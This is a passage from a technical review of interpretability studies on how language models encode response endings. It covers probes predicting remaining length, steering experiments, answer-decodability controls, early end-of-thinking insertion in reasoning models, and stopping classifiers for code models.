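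The change of target matters even for brackets. Take the 2020 sampling rule without a minimum length, and let E_d be the expected number of brackets still to come at depth d. Then

- E₀ = (1 + E₁)/2, because an empty stack ends the string half the time
- E_d = 1 + (E_{d−1} + E_{d+1})/2 at depths from 1 to m − 1
- E_m = 1 + E_{m−1}, because a full stack has to close a bracket

For m = 4, the expected remaining length is 8, 15, 20, 23 and 24 tokens at depths 0 to 4. A probe could learn these values by reading depth, even from a -EOS model, which was trained without endings. At depth 0 its best prediction is 8, although the true number is 0 half the time and averages 16 otherwise. Remaining length therefore depends partly on chance, and a probe may predict it well by reading some other property of the text, such as depth.

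### Predicting how many tokens are left

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the remaining length of a response. If EOS is token number T, the target after token t is T − t. They used three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and joined the hidden states from all layers into one vector.

Two of their seven datasets are synthetic. In these, the model counts up or down between 0 and a given number, so the prompt fixes the length of the response. The other five contain natural language: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts) and trivia (TriviaQA). The team skipped one combination of model and dataset, which left 20.

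One probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts the response's total length before the model writes anything. The statistical baseline always guesses the median length in the test set, which is the best constant guess. The probe had a lower error than the baseline in all 20 combinations. On the natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's.

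The second probe makes a new prediction after every token. Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a constant guess and with a countdown, which takes the first probe's prediction and subtracts one for each token written. These are the average errors for Llama, in tokens, with the share of test responses that the team excluded:

| Dataset | Constant guess | Countdown | Probe at every token | Excluded |
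|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 | 0% |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 | 0.5% |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 | 16% |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 | 14% |
| OpenThoughts | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 | not recorded |

The constant guess is easy to beat. Llama's GSM8K responses average about 227 tokens. If they all had exactly that length, the number of tokens remaining would run evenly from 226 down to 0, and the best constant guess would be wrong by about 57 tokens on average. A probe that read only the token's position would make no errors. A probe could therefore remove most of the baseline's 70-token error without any information about the particular response.

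The countdown is a better comparison because it already includes position. Across all three models, the probe beat it by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. In those 13, the hidden states during the response carried information that the first probe had not extracted from the prompt.

Merzouk and colleagues excluded every response that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens without an EOS, because its true length is unknown and using the cutoff length instead would have trained the probe to guess too low. But the excluded responses are the longest ones, and they make up almost a third of the OpenThoughts test set. The results on that set therefore apply only to responses that ended within the limit. They don't show whether a hidden state can be used to predict that a model is about to run past its limit, which is the most important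 failure for a study of termination to detect.

### How much the prompt's wording explains

The first probe might be responding to the type of question. Long questions tend to get long answers, and some words suggest a calculation with many steps. For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a regression on the prompt's length and words, without hidden states. The constant guess had an average error of 58.7 tokens, the text-only regression 50.5 and the probe 42.3. The regression achieved half of the probe's 16.4-token improvement over the constant guess.

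Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models chose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce responses of different lengths. When each GSM8K prompt was given ten new responses, the length of each response differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. A predictor that sees only the prompt can't do much better, so the probe's error of 42.3 tokens is fairly close to the limit. The probe closed 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and 34.8 tokens, and the text-only regression closed 34%.

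Merzouk and colleagues report no comparable regression for the probe that reads every token. A response that has reached "so the total is" will probably end soon, and a classifier given only the words written so far could learn that. They did train copies of the probe on shuffled targets, which had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe in the same run. This shows that the probe's accuracy depends on correct targets, but not whether it uses information the model has computed about its own response or cues in the recent text.

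Two further results suggest that the signal isn't limited to one dataset or to small models. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the constant guess on a different dataset in 29 of 44 tests, while probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. When a model counts to a number given in the prompt, a probe can succeed by reading that number, which doesn't help with a mathematics problem. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the probe's average error on GSM8K was 32.8 tokens, against 85.8 for the constant guess, a ratio of 0.38 compared with 0.52 for Llama. The Qwen result comes from a single training run and a different model family, so it doesn't establish that larger models encode length better.

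### "Wait" and the steering test

A probe that reads each new hidden state can raise its estimate of the remaining length, which a simple countdown cannot do. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such increases where a model retracts something it has written, usually with the word "Wait". Llama never wrote the word in its GSM8K test responses, so they used Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that makes more mistakes. It wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 responses. The predicted remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average at these points, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere.

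The probe's estimate may rise after "Wait" because the model has realised it has more work to do, but a simpler explanation is that the probe responds to the word itself. It reads the hidden state after the model has processed "Wait", and long continuations follow that word in the training data, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the word appears. The researchers matched the comparison positions by place in the response and by the probe's overall error, but not by word. Comparing occurrences of "Wait" that preceded long and short continuations would help to separate the two explanations. The estimates were also poor in absolute terms. In the example they show, the prediction jumps from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remain.

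Only the steering experiment went beyond decodability, by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues took the layer-24 part of the probe's weight vector, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token. As the multiple increased from −8 to +8, the average response length rose steadily from 155 tokens to 283, compared with 227 without steering. At +12, 58% of responses reached the cutoff.

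The direction can therefore influence length, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect is specific to it, because the researchers did not try random directions of the same size. The effect was much less orderly at the other two layers they tested. At layer 8, a push towards longer responses made them shorter, and at layer 16 the same push made 67% of them run to the cutoff. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range after seeing these results. They didn't measure whether the shortened solutions were still correct.

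Merzouk and colleagues state that steering doesn't establish that the model uses this estimate when it runs normally. A more exact test would change the state once and check whether the response grew or shrank by the matching number of tokens. Dräger ran a test of this kind on copying networks, and altering a single state made them stop exactly one copy early. The effect of a constant push at every token is harder to predict. If a model stopped when its estimate reached zero, a permanent addition to the estimate should prevent it from ever stopping.

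Another option is to remove the length information and see whether the model still stops normally, but as with amnesic probing, deleting one direction is unlikely to be enough. Jiang deleted single probe directions from small models that track a running state, and a newly fitted probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case tested. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced the models' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting directions repeatedly, up to a limit of 100, reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by under 4%.

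### Settled answers and imminent words

A probe that seems to detect a more complex property of a model may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, the November 2026 study whose state-swapping test was described earlier, measures this problem in probes meant to detect when a model has settled on its final answer.

The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and asked it to write out its reasoning. They kept the responses that ended with the right answer but named a wrong candidate first, and located the token just before that wrong candidate. From the hidden states at these 353 positions, they trained one probe to identify the candidate the model was about to name and another of the same type to identify its final answer.

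| Probe's target | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate named next | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. Someone who probed only at the end of the reasoning would have seen a high score and might have concluded that the answer was settled.

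The pattern didn't hold on multiple-choice questions, where probes on Qwen3-8B beat a guess of the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the letter mentioned next. The probes could predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was reading the model's choice rather than the solution. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and choice of positions, and the researchers couldn't determine which difference reversed the result.

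The same confusion can arise with probes for the end of a response. If the model gives EOS a high probability after the last token of the response, the hidden state there must encode that prediction. As in the even-count language, a linear probe can detect this whether or not the model represents the response as complete.

In the remaining-length study, this affects only two positions per response, the token just before EOS and EOS itself, where the answer is trivial. These make up less than 1% of a typical GSM8K response, so they can't account for the probe's average error. They could account for a good score close to the end, where a stopping rule would need the probe to be accurate. An average error of 37 tokens doesn't measure accuracy there, so a study of endings should report errors by distance from EOS.

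The study's design also suggests a stronger control. It used positions where the imminent word differs from the final answer. The equivalent for endings is a position where the response is complete but the model continues. Bracket strings contain many such positions, such as the fourth token of `([])[]`. In ordinary prose, human readers would have to identify them, and they would not always agree.

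### End markers that don't end the reasoning

An experiment on reasoning models shows that an end marker may not put a model into a finished state, even if the model's state just before the marker encodes it. These models write out their reasoning, emit an end-of-thinking token and then give their answer. To save time, some programs monitor the reasoning and insert the token early, once the model's provisional answer looks reliable.

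Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two such methods on four models and five sets of mathematics and science questions. One method inserts the end-of-thinking token when the model is confident in a trial answer, and the other when successive trial answers agree. Sometimes the model kept reasoning where its answer should have been, then emitted a second end-of-thinking token. Averaged over the five question sets, this happened in 1.3 to 33.9% of responses, depending on the model and method. It never happened when the models ended their reasoning themselves.

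The text before the second token resembled the reasoning that the program had cut off. It contained most of the occurrences of "Wait", and its length had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of tokens cut. In one model's responses to a set of mathematics problems, second tokens were rare when the program had removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of responses when it had removed more than nine-tenths.

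Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted token. They tested this by adding a constant to its attention score at every later position. For DeepSeek's R1-Distill-14B with the confidence method, the results were:

| Treatment | Second end-of-thinking token | Answer length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted token only | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
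| More attention to the inserted token | 3.8% | 667 | 75.1% |
| Second token blocked | 0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

Boosting attention to the token just before the inserted one made the problem worse, so the effect was specific to the end marker. This is evidence that the model uses the end marker, because changing its attention changed its behaviour in the predicted direction. Attention is only part of the cause, however, since the same treatment in QwQ-32B reduced second tokens only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model also produced them in 60.3% of responses when it skipped the reasoning phase, which suggests that it learned the habit in training.

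The extra reasoning was sometimes useful. Among the MATH responses in which R1-Distill-14B had continued reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% when more attention to the marker made the model stop, evidently too soon in some cases.

Blocking the second token removed the symptom, but the model still reasoned for longer, much as the +EOS LSTM still produced wrong actions in SCAN when EOS was blocked. In both cases, controlling a token did not control the state behind it. This mismatch is harder to see with EOS, because the program stops generating as soon as the token appears. A probe that triggers EOS will therefore always end the text, even if the model would have kept writing.

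### Code and JSON

For programming languages and data formats, a parser can supply the missing label by determining whether the text so far is complete. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) uses a parser to restrict a model to legal continuations as it writes a program, and that parser includes this check. Running the check after every token would produce a may-end label at each position in real code.

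There seems to be no published study that trains a probe to predict whether code or JSON (a common text format for structured data) may legally end at a given point. A JSON object is complete only at its final closing brace, and only blank space may follow, so each document would supply just one positive example, at a point where the text must end. The formal language aⁿbⁿ poses the same problems. A file with one JSON object per line would work better, because it may end after any line.

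A Python file can legally end at many points. The prefix `x = 1` is a complete program, while `x = (1` and `if x:` are not. A prefix is complete exactly when a new, unindented statement such as `import os` could start on the next line. A model has to track this to predict code well, just as a bracket model has to track when the stack is empty, so a successful probe would be weak evidence of learned termination.

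The closest published work is a tool for stopping code models that write too much. In *When to Stop?*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write single functions in four programming languages. Depending on the model and language, 59 to 100% of the outputs continued with unwanted functions, tests or comments. On the Python tasks, CodeLlama-7B never emitted EOS within the 300-token limit. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training on whole files, where more code usually follows a finished function. Similarly, none of the training strings for the 2020 +EOS bracket models ended at an early empty stack.

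Guo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's last-layer hidden states, with the model's weights frozen. A parser, or ChatGPT where the parser failed, found the end of the requested function and any functions it called. On a hand-labelled test set, precision (the share of "stop" answers that were right) and recall (the share of unwanted tokens found) both exceeded 0.95. A majority vote over each line decided when to stop, so one false alarm could not cut a function short. For CodeLlama-7B on Python, the average time per task fell from 9.4 seconds to 2.1, while the share of solutions that passed their tests fell only from 41.2% to 41.0%.

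The probe worked well as a stopping rule, but its label is 0 at the token that completes the function, where a may-end label would be 1. The probe's label becomes 1 only on the next line, once the model has begun to write something unwanted. By then the text often shows that the function has ended, for example with a new `def`. A rule that looked for such words might have done nearly as well on many outputs, so the high scores are weak evidence that the hidden states represent completeness.

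Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, used a label closer to syntax. They tested whether a linear probe on two models fixing bugs in real software could detect if the program currently parsed or compiled. The area under the ROC curve reached 0.78 on a benchmark where 52 to 57% of the labels were positive, but stayed below 0.60 on another where over 92% were positive. They attribute the difference to this imbalance, which left the probe few broken programs to learn from. Their label describes the files the model is editing and stays the same until its next edit, so it doesn't show whether the text the model is writing could end at a given token.

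Other work on code has probed for structure but not for endings. *AST-Probe* (2022) recovered syntax trees from the hidden states of code models. Jiang probed for the number of open brackets in real Python functions, where deep nesting is so rare that ordinary and balanced accuracy differed by as much as 0.55. The count included brackets inside comments and strings, which a parser would ignore.

The best evidence that a code model uses nesting information comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies transformers trained with most of their weights set to zero so that people can trace the computation. One model had to close flat lists with `]` and nested lists with `]]`. It detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over the text so far, stored the result in a single channel as the list's depth, and compared it with a threshold to choose the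 ending. Because the model relied on an average, the researchers could predict that unmatched opening brackets earlier in the text would cause errors.
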